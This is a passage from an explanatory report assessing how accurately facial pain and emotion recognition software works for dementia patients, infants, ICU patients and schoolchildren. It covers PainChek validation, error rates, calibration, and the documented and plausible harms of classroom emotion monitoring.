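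They trained the model on two collections. UNBC-McMaster has 48,398 video frames of 25 people with shoulder pain. The other, from the University of Regina in Canada, has recordings of 102 older adults at rest and during a painful procedure. Trained coders scored 95 of these adults, 48 of whom had severe dementia and lived in care homes.

In *SynPain*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) retrained the model and tested it on the Regina recordings. It scored a frame that showed pain higher than one that didn't about 78 per cent of the time, and did slightly better on people with dementia (79 per cent) than on healthy people (76 per cent). But only 12.5 per cent of the frames showed pain, and the model's average precision was 34.5, where random ranking would score about 12.5 and perfect ranking 100. Many frames without pain therefore ranked above frames with it.

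Coders labelled a frame as showing pain if they saw the facial movements associated with pain, so even a model that matched their labels perfectly would miss any pain that the face didn't show. If a resident's hip hurts all day, staff may also take her "neutral" picture while she is in pain, and the model would then treat that face as normal.

Using the painful event as the reference is a stricter test. In Gkikas, Fang and colleagues' *ReFace* (2026), volunteers received electric pulses, some just strong enough to hurt and others as strong as they could tolerate. The model classified ten-second videos of their faces as showing no pain, low pain or high pain. It was right 56 per cent of the time, the best published result on this test. The three answers were equally common, so guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. The test set had only 12 people, and healthy volunteers who know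 they can stop the pulses may grimace less than patients. Still, the low score suggests that detecting pain is much harder for software than detecting a grimace.

Stopyn and colleagues ran the first live test of the pairwise system on healthy older adults, who did three safe tasks involving heat or cold in a laboratory. The system worked better on stronger expressions, and better on women than on men even though their average pain scores were similar. Taati and colleagues say a trial is under way in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan but give no results. Until its results are available, there is little evidence of how well the system works when residents turn away, doze or eat.

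### What artificial faces revealed

The Regina collection is too small to compare ethnic groups, and severe pain is rare in every collection because researchers can't ethically cause it. Taati and colleagues therefore used a commercial image generator to make SynPAIN, a set of 10,710 pictures of 5,355 invented people. Each person has one neutral picture and one that shows either pain or something else, such as talking or laughing. The set covers five ethnic groups and two age ranges, 20 to 35 and 75 to 93, and cost less than $800 to produce.

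The pairwise model was noticeably worse at separating pain from other expressions in some groups than in others. Given one picture of pain and one of another expression, it ranked them correctly 73 per cent of the time for young faces and 66 per cent for old ones, and 75 per cent of the time for women and 67 per cent for men. Among older faces, its lowest score for any ethnic group was 62 per cent, for East Asian faces. The gap between women and men also appeared in the live test, and a likely reason is that 74 of the 95 people with coded recordings in the Regina collection were women.

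FaceReader, the commercial package used in several earlier studies, often failed to find a face at all, especially when the face showed pain. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which it found no face.

| Group | Neutral faces | Faces showing pain |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.7 | 29.9 |
| South Asian | 2.3 | 17.1 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| White | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| East Asian | 0.0 | 3.3 |
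| All | 1.2 | 12.4 |

It also failed on 6.8 per cent of old faces and 1.2 per cent of young ones. If it failed in the same way on a ward, it would be most likely to fail when a patient grimaced, and much more likely to fail for Black patients than for white ones.

Nobody in these pictures was in pain, which limits what we can conclude from them. Some of the generator's instructions named movements from the pain index, such as "lowered brow", so the pain pictures' higher scores on that index are unsurprising. The generator may also draw pain less clearly on some groups, since a model trained only on the old faces did worse on other old faces (64 per cent) than a model trained only on young ones (70 per cent). With Wang's photographs of real people, by contrast, training on older faces had nearly closed the age gap. FaceReader's failures to find a face are more convincing evidence, because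 every picture clearly contains one.

Adding SynPAIN's faces of older adults to the real training data raised the pairwise model's average precision on the Regina recordings from 34.5 to 36.9. Its ability to rank a painful frame above a painless one hardly changed, and fell slightly for people with dementia.

*Pain in 3D* (Lin, Mehraban and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer set of artificial pictures in which each action unit is set directly, so every picture has an exact pain index. Training on this set considerably improved a newer type of model, but it still predicted the index on the shoulder-pain videos no better than the pairwise model. The paper calls the set balanced by ethnicity, though only 82 of its 2,500 identities are Black.

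### PainChek

PainChek, an app from an Australian company, is already widely used. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* analyses 2,125,022 PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing-home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom between 2018 and 2023. *Digital Approaches to Pain Assessment Across Older Adults*, a 2026 review, found ten studies of digital pain tools for older people, seven of which tested PainChek or its forerunner.

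A carer points a phone at the resident's face for three seconds, and the software checks for nine facial signs of pain. The carer then answers yes or no to 33 questions about the resident's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign adds one point. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild, 12 to 15 moderate and 16 or more severe.

The face therefore contributes at most 9 of the 42 points. A resident who shows all nine facial signs and nothing else is rated as having "mild pain", and one who shows only six of them is rated as having "no pain". A resident whose face doesn't move at all can still reach "severe" through the carer's answers. PainChek's accuracy figures are for a digital checklist with an automatic facial component, so they don't show how accurately a camera alone would assess pain.

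The main US study involved 103 nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. Two raters assessed each resident at the same time, one with PainChek and the other with the Abbey Pain Scale, an established checklist. Neither saw the other's scores. The table combines results from *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, a page on PainChek's support site, with the predictive values that Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025) reported in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*. Two of the five people who wrote that paper work for PainChek.

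| Pain level | Abbey ratings that PainChek matched | PainChek ratings that Abbey confirmed | PainChek ratings that a repeat test confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 75.5% | 82% |
| Mild | 69.1% | 89% | 56% |
| Moderate | 75% | 82.8% | 53% |
| Severe | 83.3% | 38.3% | 25% |

Agreement on mild pain fell below the target set in advance. Fewer than four in ten of PainChek's severe pain ratings matched the Abbey scale, and only a quarter matched a repeat test with PainChek. The company acknowledges that few residents had severe pain and that the app's accuracy for it is uncertain. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the Abbey scale, since its scores were less consistent than PainChek's when raters repeated the assessment (0.59 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

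The Abbey scale is also a fairly easy test for PainChek. Sampson and colleagues note that the two tools have similar conceptual foundations, so one would expect them to agree. Brett and Severn, who reviewed the evidence for Canadian health services in 2023, report that British guidelines recommend PAINAD for people with severe cognitive impairment but not the Abbey scale. They found that every available study was conducted by PainChek staff or funded by the company. Each had fewer than 40 participants, at least 90 per cent of whom were white, and none tested whether using the app improved pain treatment.

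Sampson and colleagues in London have since tested PainChek against PAINAD on 63 hospital patients with dementia, and they conclude that it is valid and reliable. The two scores correlated at 0.79 after patients had moved, for instance from bed to chair. At rest the correlation was only 0.53, and the ratings differed considerably. With PainChek, 86 per cent of assessments were rated "no pain", while 40 per cent of patients were rated as having pain on PAINAD and 43 per cent on the Abbey scale.

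PainChek may have missed pain in many of these patients, or the other checklists may have counted breathlessness and confusion as pain. The patients' own answers might have helped show which was true. Sampson and colleagues say that self-report wasn't possible in this group, but nearly two in five had mild or very mild dementia, and some of them could probably have answered a simple question.

Brett and Severn describe a study in which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents of Australian care homes had lower total pain scores than other residents. The difference disappeared when researchers used only the facial score, which the app produces automatically. Carers may have been overlooking these residents' pain when they answered the app's other questions, and a camera could help to reveal that kind of bias.

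In October 2025 the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2025), allowed the PainChek app onto the American market as a prescription device. Trained health workers may use it only to help assess pain in nursing-home residents who have moderate to severe dementia and can't communicate verbally. The FDA's order requires a statement that the app isn't a stand-alone diagnostic tool, and lists the risk that a falsely low score leaves pain untreated. PainChek's *Validated in the US and proven globally* says the app also meets regulatory standards in Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Singapore, Malaysia, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

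The US study excluded people who couldn't fully move their faces, such as those with facial palsy. Brett and Severn report that earlier work also left out people with Parkinson's disease or stroke. So the validation figures don't cover some of the residents whose pain is hardest to see.

### Babies and children

Babies can't describe pain, but they grimace. According to Prkachin and Hammal, the movements that most consistently accompany pain in newborns are a bulging brow, tightly squeezed eyes and a deepened fold between nose and mouth.

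PainChek sells a separate app for babies aged 1 to 12 months. It scores a three-second video of the face with no questions for the carer, so it depends on face reading much more than the adult version does. Brett and Severn found one study in which it correctly detected pain during immunisations and another in which its scores correlated with two established scales. Both studies looked at brief pain from a procedure. Nobody has shown that the app can tell pain from hunger or fright, which can look much the same on a baby's face, and a parent would need it to do this to find out why a baby is crying at night.

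A still face is also weak evidence that a newborn feels nothing. In 2008, Rebeccah Slater and colleagues measured blood flow in newborns' brains during heel pricks, and sometimes the brain responded even though the baby's face didn't change. A brain response doesn't prove that a baby felt pain, but it is a good reason not to rely on the face alone.

For older children, *AI-Driven vision large language framework for pediatric pain assessment* (2026) describes a vision-language system that scores the face, legs and general activity in still images from two surveillance cameras. Its scores were about as precise as those of senior pain experts, and its developers want it to assist trainee nurses and parents. Scoring the legs makes sense because a child who holds his face still may draw up his knees. But the system was again tested against the judgement of onlookers, who in the experiment by Boerner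 and colleagues were least accurate when a child's pain was genuine.

### Patients under sedation

Patients in intensive care often can't speak because they have a breathing tube or are sedated, and staff may not recognise how much pain they are in. *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, a 2026 study of patients recovering from anaesthesia, notes that health professionals may systematically underestimate pain.

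Intensive care also hides or suppresses much of the facial movement that a camera needs to detect pain. Tape and tubes can cover the nose and upper lip, which supply up to 5 of the index's 16 points. Many sedatives make patients drowsy without relieving pain, so a patient's face may relax while the pain continues. Some patients on ventilators receive drugs that paralyse their muscles. They could be in agony and still score zero on the index, or 1 if someone has closed their eyes.

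For patients who can still move, nurses use scales that include muscle tension and whether the patient is fighting the ventilator. A nurse can feel rigidity by bending the patient's arm, which a camera can't do. PainChek's US authorisation doesn't cover intensive care.

*Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026) reported in September that Cori Espelien, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Virginia, is developing software that measures small facial muscle movements in videos and relates them to pain. The software is intended for patients who cannot report their pain, including infants, people with dementia and people with breathing tubes. Espelien is still working on the model's accuracy and has not yet tested it in clinics. The article gives no accuracy figures.

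### Pain, anger and disgust

A pain detector also has to ignore faces that only resemble pain. The table scores five invented faces with the pain index.

| Person | Brow | Eyes tightened | Nose or lip raised | Eyes closed | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man wincing as a nurse turns him | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Man angry with his neighbour | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Woman laughing with her eyes shut | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
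| Woman with a slightly lowered brow | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Man asleep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The angry man scores as high as the man in pain, so the total score alone can't separate them. A model trained on whole faces could learn to tell them apart, because the man in pain has closed his eyes and raised his lip. Software adds errors of its own. When FaceReader scored the SynPAIN pictures, the average index was 6.7 for pain, 4.3 for other expressions such as talking and laughing, and 2.9 for neutral faces, which should score close to zero.

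Tessier, Mazet and colleagues (2024), in *Facial representations of complex affective states combining pain and a negative emotion*, asked 28 healthy adults to read short scenes involving pain, either alone or with anger, disgust, fear or sadness. The participants then made the matching expression themselves and set it on a computer-generated face. Tessier and colleagues conclude that pain, anger and disgust have similar facial representations, while those of fear and sadness differ from them.

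That is a warning for developers, but it doesn't show that the three faces are indistinguishable. Every scene included pain, so the study didn't compare an angry face with a pained one. It also recorded what people think such faces look like, which may differ from the faces they make when something hurts. Tessier and colleagues cite earlier work on photographs of people in pain, which found that their expressions overlapped only slightly with those of each negative emotion. Tightening around the eyes together with closed eyelids seems to be the most distinctive part of the pain face.

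Pain often occurs together with emotions such as anger. A woman whose hip hurts may also be angry with the carer who moved her. In one study of blood sampling that Tessier and colleagues describe, patients who showed more disgust, fear and sadness also showed stronger expressions of pain. Software that must choose between "anger" and "pain" would miss one of them when a patient feels both.

### What a score of zero means

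A pain index of zero means the coder or software detected none of the six facial movements in that frame. The person may be comfortable. They may also be in pain that doesn't show because they are between grimaces, because Parkinson's disease or medication has reduced their facial movement, or because they have never shown pain much.

Pain detectors may miss long-lasting pain because the recordings used to train them mostly capture reactions to something sudden, such as heat or the movement of a sore shoulder. Someone whose back has ached for ten years may not grimace each time it hurts. Sampson and colleagues classified the pain of 54 hospital patients and found that only one had purely acute pain. The others had chronic pain, sometimes with acute pain as well.

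Some pain scores of zero are artifacts of the software. Most frames in realistic video show no pain, so a model can achieve a low average error by predicting scores close to zero for everyone. Lin and colleagues added a separate pain-or-no-pain output to their model because it might otherwise score faint but real expressions of pain near zero. A system that can't find the face should report that it has no reading, because recording a zero would make a patient whose face is hidden appear comfortable.

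PainChek's "no pain" result needs to be interpreted with similar care, because a person can show up to six signs of pain and still receive it. In the US study, about a quarter of the assessments that PainChek rated "no pain" showed some pain on the Abbey scale.

A low score is more informative when staff take it while the person is moving, since movement often reveals pain that doesn't show at rest. It is more informative still if the person is known to grimace when something hurts. If staff suspect pain despite a low score, a doctor can prescribe a painkiller and see what changes. For example, if a man hits out when carers lift his arm but stops after a few days of regular paracetamol, he was probably in pain despite his low score.

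## How error rates become false alarms and missed distress

A head teacher who gets an alert about a pupil wants to know how likely the pupil is to be in distress. This is the predictive value, the share of flagged pupils who are in distress, and it depends heavily on how common distress is. She can't get it from sensitivity alone, which is the share of pupils in distress whom the software flags.

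### One check of 1,000 pupils

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of a school's 1,000 pupils are in acute distress one morning, and that its software has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distress | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not in distress | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The software finds 16 of the 20 and misses 4. It also flags 98 pupils who are fine, so only 16 of its 114 alarms are right, or 14 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of people in distress:

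$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the share of all pupils the software flags correctly (0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016). The denominator adds the share it flags wrongly (0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098).

A vendor could truthfully call this software 90 per cent accurate because it classifies 898 pupils correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 980 correctly.

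*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes the medical version of the mistake of going from "angry people scowl" to "people who scowl are angry". About 86 per cent of patients with prostate cancer test positive on a common blood test, but this does not mean that a patient who tests positive almost certainly has cancer.

When distress is rare, the predictive value depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. Catching all 20 distressed pupils would raise it only to 17 per cent, while a specificity of 99 per cent would raise it to 62 per cent. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports the same pattern in antibody tests. If 1 per cent of people had antibodies, about 80 per cent of positive results from several of the less specific tests would be false.

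The school example probably overstates how many of the 20 the software would find. In the experiments that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, people made the expected face in only 22 per cent of emotional episodes. At that rate, software that relied only on the expected face would find about 4 of the 20, even if it detected that face perfectly.

### When distress is common

According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, sensitivity and specificity are fairly stable properties of a test, while predictive value changes with the population. Distress is much more common in a care home than in a school. *The process of pain assessment in people with dementia*, a review, reports documented pain in 35 to 43 per cent of nursing-home residents with dementia, and a possible rate of 60 to 80 per cent.

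Suppose 40 of 100 care home residents are in pain and the home uses software with the same error rates as the school's. It flags 32 residents correctly and 6 wrongly, so 84 per cent of its alarms are right. False alarms are the main problem in the school, but in the care home it is the 8 residents in pain whom the software misses. About one in eight of the residents it doesn't flag is in pain, whereas only about one in 220 unflagged pupils is in distress.

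Rarity also helps to explain why repeat tests confirmed so few of PainChek's "severe" ratings.

### Ten checks instead of one

A camera checks the same people repeatedly. If each check has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an untroubled pupil, and the errors are independent, a pupil has a $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent, chance of getting through ten checks without a false alarm. The other 65 per cent, 638 of the 980 untroubled pupils, are wrongly flagged at least once.

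In breast screening, for example, Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) found in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* that 8.2 per cent of annual digital mammograms led to a false recall. They estimated that 56.3 per cent of women would have at least one false recall in ten years, close to the 57.5 per cent that independent errors would produce. But the risk varied between women. For those in their forties, it ranged from 40 per cent with almost entirely fatty breasts to 74 per cent with fairly dense ones. A camera that samples every ten minutes makes as many checks in an hour and a half as annual screening does in ten years.

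If errors were independent, repeated checks could even reduce false alarms, because the school could ignore any pupil flagged fewer than five times in ten checks. The table shows how well that rule works in two illustrative cases. In the first, every untroubled pupil has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm at each check. In the second, the software misreads a tenth of them 55 per cent of the time and the rest 5 per cent, so the average is still 10 per cent. In both cases, the 20 pupils in distress remain so throughout, and each check has an independent 80 per cent chance of flagging each of them.

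| | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Untroubled pupils with at least one alarm | 638 | 452 |
| Untroubled pupils with five or more | 2 | 72 |
| Predictive value of five or more alarms | 93% | 22% |

When the errors are concentrated, fewer pupils get a false alarm, but 72 of them look like confirmed cases. Misses can be concentrated too. If the four pupils the software misses are the ones who hide their distress, it may miss them at all ten checks.

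### Why errors fall on the same people

The cause of a wrong reading is usually still there at the next check. A resident with a creased brow will still have it, and a boy who smiles when frightened will probably smile at the next injection too.

*Test-Time Adaptation via Cache Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition in Videos* (2026) compared ten ways of adapting a model to individuals, using videos of ten people in a heat-pain experiment, and found that scores varied widely from person to person. Every method scored 99 or 100 out of 100 for one person, but none scored above 44 for another. The method with the best average (78.6) scored 33 for that second person. All ten methods started from the same model, which may explain why they failed on the same person.

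Buying a second product wouldn't necessarily solve this. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared how three commercial services labelled the faces in RAF-DB. The services were wrong on 28, 34 and 39 per cent of the images. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 4 per cent of the images, but they were all wrong on 15 per cent. Some of those images may have the wrong reference label, which would make every service look mistaken. However, Toups and colleagues had no trouble labelling the faces in a sample of shared failures from another collection.

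Improvements also tended to help people whom rival systems already read correctly. Across image, speech and text services, cases that both rivals got wrong made up 27 per cent of the possible improvements but only about 10 per cent of the actual ones.

Asking the same model again is an even weaker check, because when a model tends to repeat its errors, five identical answers are closer to one independent answer than to five. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on pictures of people's eyes and found that its errors were far more consistent from run to run than human errors.

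### A ward with younger and older patients

A system can have very different error rates for two groups of patients. Suppose a hospital monitors 100 younger and 100 older patients, with 20 in distress in each group. Its software treats any "sad" or "angry" label as an alarm and detects 80 per cent of the patients in distress. Its specificity, the share of patients not in distress for whom it raises no alarm, is 90 per cent for younger patients. For older patients it is 38 per cent, based on the 62 per cent of neutral faces that Wang's AffectNet-trained models labelled sad or angry.

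Among the younger patients, the software raises 16 correct alarms and 8 false ones, for a predictive value of 67 per cent. Among the older patients, it raises 16 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, for a predictive value of 24 per cent. The hospital might see only the overall specificity of 64 per cent, which differs from the specificity in each group.

The 62 per cent comes from photographs of people posing a neutral face in a studio, and the other inputs are illustrative. Real patients also smile and talk, and the models recognised happy faces almost perfectly at every age, so a ward might have fewer false alarms. Missed fear would be the bigger problem with the models trained on RAF-DB, whose recognition of fear fell by 37 percentage points on older faces. If sensitivity to distress fell by the same amount, the software would detect about 9 of the 20 distressed older patients instead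 of 16.

### Choosing a threshold

The right alert threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a miss is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, and a pupil has a probability *p* of being in distress. Ignoring her has an expected cost of *pR*, and checking on her has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The two are equal when:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+R}$$

Staff should check on anyone whose probability is higher than that. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

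In the school, 14 per cent of alarms are right, so responding to them is worthwhile only if a miss is at least six times as bad as a false alarm. The next table compares five policies, counting the harm of each false alarm as 1. The strict setting has a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, while the loose setting has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent. These figures are also illustrative.

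| Policy | Missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts 10 | Cost if a miss counts 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 20 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Strict | 10 | 20 | 120 | 1,020 |
| Original | 4 | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Loose | 1 | 294 | 304 | 394 |
| Check on everyone | 0 | 980 | 980 | 980 |

The strict setting is best if a miss counts as much as 10 false alarms, and the loose one if it counts as much as 100. The right weight depends largely on what an alarm leads to. If a teacher quietly asks a pupil whether she is all right, a false alarm does little harm and a loose setting makes sense. A false alarm that leads to a sedative does far more harm.

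The totals don't show who the errors harm. A total of 98 false alarms could mean one each for 98 pupils or repeated alarms for the same ten, which seems clearly worse.

### When 0.9 does not mean 90 per cent

The rule for choosing a threshold needs a probability, but software produces a confidence score. The two match only if the software is calibrated, so that, for example, predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). That survey of object-detection software explains that calibration often breaks when a model is used in new conditions and is difficult to restore without labelled examples from them.

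The usual test, which *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) sets out, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose software labels 40 faces with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 60 per cent right, then labels 60 faces with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 55 per cent right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15.

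*Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026), from Durham University, tested four public models on video clips that had each been labelled by ten annotators. The models were most overconfident on the clips that annotators disagreed about most, where their errors reached 0.28, compared with 0.09 to 0.16 overall.

The team built a model with an error of 0.036 that can also return no answer. When it did so for the riskiest fifth of the clips, the share of wrong answers fell from about 28 to 19 per cent. But it most often returned no answer for disgust and fear. A ward that used it would get fewer wrong readings partly because it got fewer readings of frightened patients. Staff would therefore have to treat "no answer" as a reason to check on the patient.

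A model can also have a low average calibration error and still be badly calibrated on one kind of face. The AffectNet-trained models in the study of older faces had a calibration error of only 0.03 to 0.06 at every age, according to Wang, even though they misread most older neutral faces. Calibration error is calculated over bins of predictions with similar confidence, so overconfidence about neutral faces can cancel out underconfidence about other faces in the same bin. A care home should therefore check calibration on residents' resting faces separately.

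Calibration also depends on how common distress is. Suppose a developer calibrates software on data in which half the people are in distress, and a score of 0.9 there means a 90 per cent chance of distress, or odds of 9 to 1. In the school, the odds before any reading are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The same score then gives odds of 9 to 49, a probability of about 16 per cent.

### Compared with a teacher or a busy nurse

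People miss a lot of distress too. In one American school district, teachers picked out half of the nine- to eleven-year-olds who repeatedly reported signs of depression, and wrongly picked about 16 per cent of those who reported typical levels. Family doctors did about as well with adults in *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care*, a meta-analysis that found a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 81 per cent. With depression in about 22 per cent of patients, 42 per cent of positive diagnoses were right.

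The threshold for counting a patient as distressed affects nurses' error rates as well as software's. *Detection of psychological distress by practice nurses in general practice* compared English nurses' judgements with questionnaires completed by 1,710 patients. When the nurses had to identify significant distress, their sensitivity was 16 per cent and their specificity 96 per cent. When any distress counted, sensitivity was 58 per cent and specificity 66 per cent. On the stricter criterion, individual nurses found between 0 and 61 per cent of the distressed patients, so a camera might help some nurses much more than others.

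Care home staff often don't use the pain assessment methods they have. In *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia*, Resnick, McPherson and colleagues (2026) studied 156 residents in seven Maryland homes. Staff mostly asked residents to recall their pain over the past five days, and found pain in 13 per cent of those they asked. Researchers who used the PAINAD checklist to observe residents during an activity found it in 27 per cent. Staff had used observation with only 14 of the 66 residents with the most severe cognitive impairment. The two methods cover different periods and the study doesn't report how far they agreed, so we can't calculate the staff's sensitivity from it. But the results suggest that watching residents while they move would find pain that staff now miss, without a camera.

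Hypothetical software with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent would outperform all these teachers, doctors and nurses. But the studies of people compared their judgements with interviews or with people's own answers, whereas most published scores for emotion software compare its output with onlookers' labels. A fair comparison would test both against the same reference, on the same people.

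It would also have to count the distressed pupils the software finds that teachers miss. Suppose teachers already notice 10 of the 20 distressed pupils. If the software's misses are unrelated to the teachers', it will find 8 of the other 10. But if those 10 are mostly children who hide their distress behind a smile, software trained on onlookers' labels will probably miss most of them too. The school would then get 98 false alarms, and teachers would already have noticed most of the distressed pupils the software found.

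## What goes wrong when a reading guides a decision about a child or a patient

Staff could respond to the 98 false alarms in the school example with kind questions or with entries in a disciplinary file, and the error rate would be the same. Monitoring itself also causes some harm, even when every reading is right.

The evidence is better for schools than for patients. Journalists and campaigners have described emotion monitoring in Chinese classrooms in some detail, including what pupils thought of it. Most of the research on patients measured how often the software is wrong, not what staff did next. Only a few harms have been observed in the people concerned. Many others are plausible, but we know only that the software makes the error and have to guess at its consequence.

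### Distress that the system reports as calm

When software misses a child's distress, she is worse off than she would be without it only if the adults around her become less watchful because the software rates her as fine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users of automated systems in other settings, such as aviation, also overlook problems that the system fails to flag.

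Teachers probably depend on the screen most when they teach remotely. During the pandemic, schools in Hong Kong used 4 Little Trees, a learning platform that tracks points on pupils' faces through a computer or tablet camera while they do tests and homework. It identifies emotions including happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and fear. CNN (2021) reported that the number of schools using it had grown from 34 to 83 in a year. Its founder, Viola Lam, said it was 85 per cent accurate in Hong Kong. Pascale Fung, who directed an AI research centre there, told CNN that 60 or 70 per cent was a realistic hope for more complex emotions, such as anxiety.

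If a girl panics over fractions at home but keeps a composed face, the software would probably label her neutral, and her teacher can't see her crying after she shuts the laptop. This harm is plausible, but CNN described no child whose distress the platform had missed. The evidence of benefit is just as thin, because the claim that pupils do 10 per cent better in exams after using the platform also came from Lam.

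False reassurance is a greater risk in preschools. Meezao, a Chinese company, scans preschoolers' faces more than 1,000 times a day and sends reports to teachers and parents, according to the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 (2021). Its founder linked the product to a 2017 scandal in which teachers at a Beijing kindergarten reportedly abused children with pills and needles, and said emotion readings could help administrators notice hidden dangers. He also described a trial in which the software found fear on many children's faces when an athletic-looking male stranger entered the room.

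That trial provides little evidence about abuse by someone the children see every day. A child who is afraid of her teacher may go quiet instead of showing the expected fearful expression. If administrators take a month of calm reports as evidence that nothing is wrong, they may be slower to believe a child who says otherwise.

Some tools are also worse at detecting the feelings that matter most. Synced (2020) reported on EmotionCues, which charts how students' emotions change during a lesson. Its developers tested it at a Hong Kong university and a Japanese kindergarten. It detected obvious emotions such as joy better than anger and sadness, where it still needed improvement. A teacher who relied on such a tool could easily think a class was happier than it was.

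The closest thing to a documented case with patients involves the pain app PainChek, which sometimes reported "no pain" when another checklist indicated pain. This doesn't show that anyone went without a painkiller, since a nurse who sees a resident flinch can still call a doctor. None of the studies in Brett and Severn's review tested how the app affected treatment, so they don't show whether it helps or harms patients.

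### Distress or anger that isn't there

The opposite error is to attribute a feeling to someone who doesn't have it. Staff may then discipline, sedate or refer that person, or put the reading in a lasting record.

The best-known classroom case, described by ARTICLE 19, is Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School in eastern China. In May 2018 the school presented a system developed with Hikvision, the world's biggest maker of surveillance cameras. Three cameras at the front of the room scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds for seven emotions and six behaviours, such as writing or resting one's head on the desk. The system graded pupils A, B or C. Twenty minutes into each lesson, the names of inattentive pupils appeared on the teacher's screen for three minutes. Monitors in the corridors showed how many pupils were making "sour faces".

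The school said it had tried the system on only two classes of tenth-graders. Some pupils noticed that attentive classmates sometimes got a C. The school said the only behaviour that counted against anyone was resting their head on the desk, so perhaps the cameras mistook bending over a book for resting, or the grade depended on more than the school admitted. The only evidence of mislabelling is what pupils noticed, and no punishment is documented. One teacher glanced at the screen during lessons but had never criticised a pupil for appearing on it.

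The vice principal acknowledged that the system might mark ill pupils as inattentive, and suggested that the school nurse's office could keep "white lists" of them. The lists would spare pupils an unfair C only if the school already knew they were ill. A boy with an unnoticed fever would still get a C, when he needed someone to ask why his head was down. In spring 2019 the school announced that it had stopped assessing facial expressions, but it continued to score behaviour.

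Classroom software from another company, Taigusys, displays "problem student warnings" with emotions such as sadness and fear. It also sorts pupils into types, including a "falsely earnest type" who listens attentively but gets bad grades. Even a correct reading could do harm, because the warning presents a frightened child to the teacher as a problem. ARTICLE 19 based this description on the product's interface, so it covers what teachers could see but not how they responded.

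Hanwang Education's system photographs the whole class once a second and produces weekly behaviour scores that parents and teachers can read in an app. One pupil at a Beijing school that worked with Hanwang feared that universities would learn when he had been inattentive, though no such disclosure is documented.

American schools have installed devices designed to detect aggression in people's voices. When the news organisation ProPublica tested one of these devices with teenage students in 2019, it raised false alarms at sounds such as laughing, coughing and cheering, and often missed high-pitched screams. The students were acting and the device had no camera, so the test doesn't show how well software reads faces.

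For patients, the clearest risk is in care homes. Wang warns that a system may mistake an older person's resting face for sadness or anger, and that this false reading of distress may inform a clinical judgement. The Taiwanese day-care system predicts dementia symptoms from mood labels, so if it labels a woman's creased brow as anger, she could appear more disturbed than she is. A doctor who sees only the score might then prescribe a sedative.

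This harm is plausible but undocumented. Even without emotion recognition software, staff already give antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia who turn out to be in pain. Researchers would have to compare prescriptions in care homes with and without cameras to find out whether the cameras make this more or less common.

### When the reading outweighs the person's own account

A reading can also override what people say about themselves, or what someone who knows them says. This can happen even if readings are rarely wrong, because a reading matters only when it disagrees with those accounts.

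In August 2026, 20 families in Shenzhen tried an emotion app at a community event for children. The children photographed their faces, entered their current mood and received an "emotion report", the journalist 李 (2026) writes in *当童心遇上AI 吉华街道亲子活动让孩子"看见"自己的情绪*. The enthusiastic article says this was the first time the children could "see" their emotional state so directly, but it gives no measure of what they learned. If the report differed from the mood a young child had just entered, the child might well conclude that the app was right. The children then modelled their feelings in clay, which did not carry this risk.

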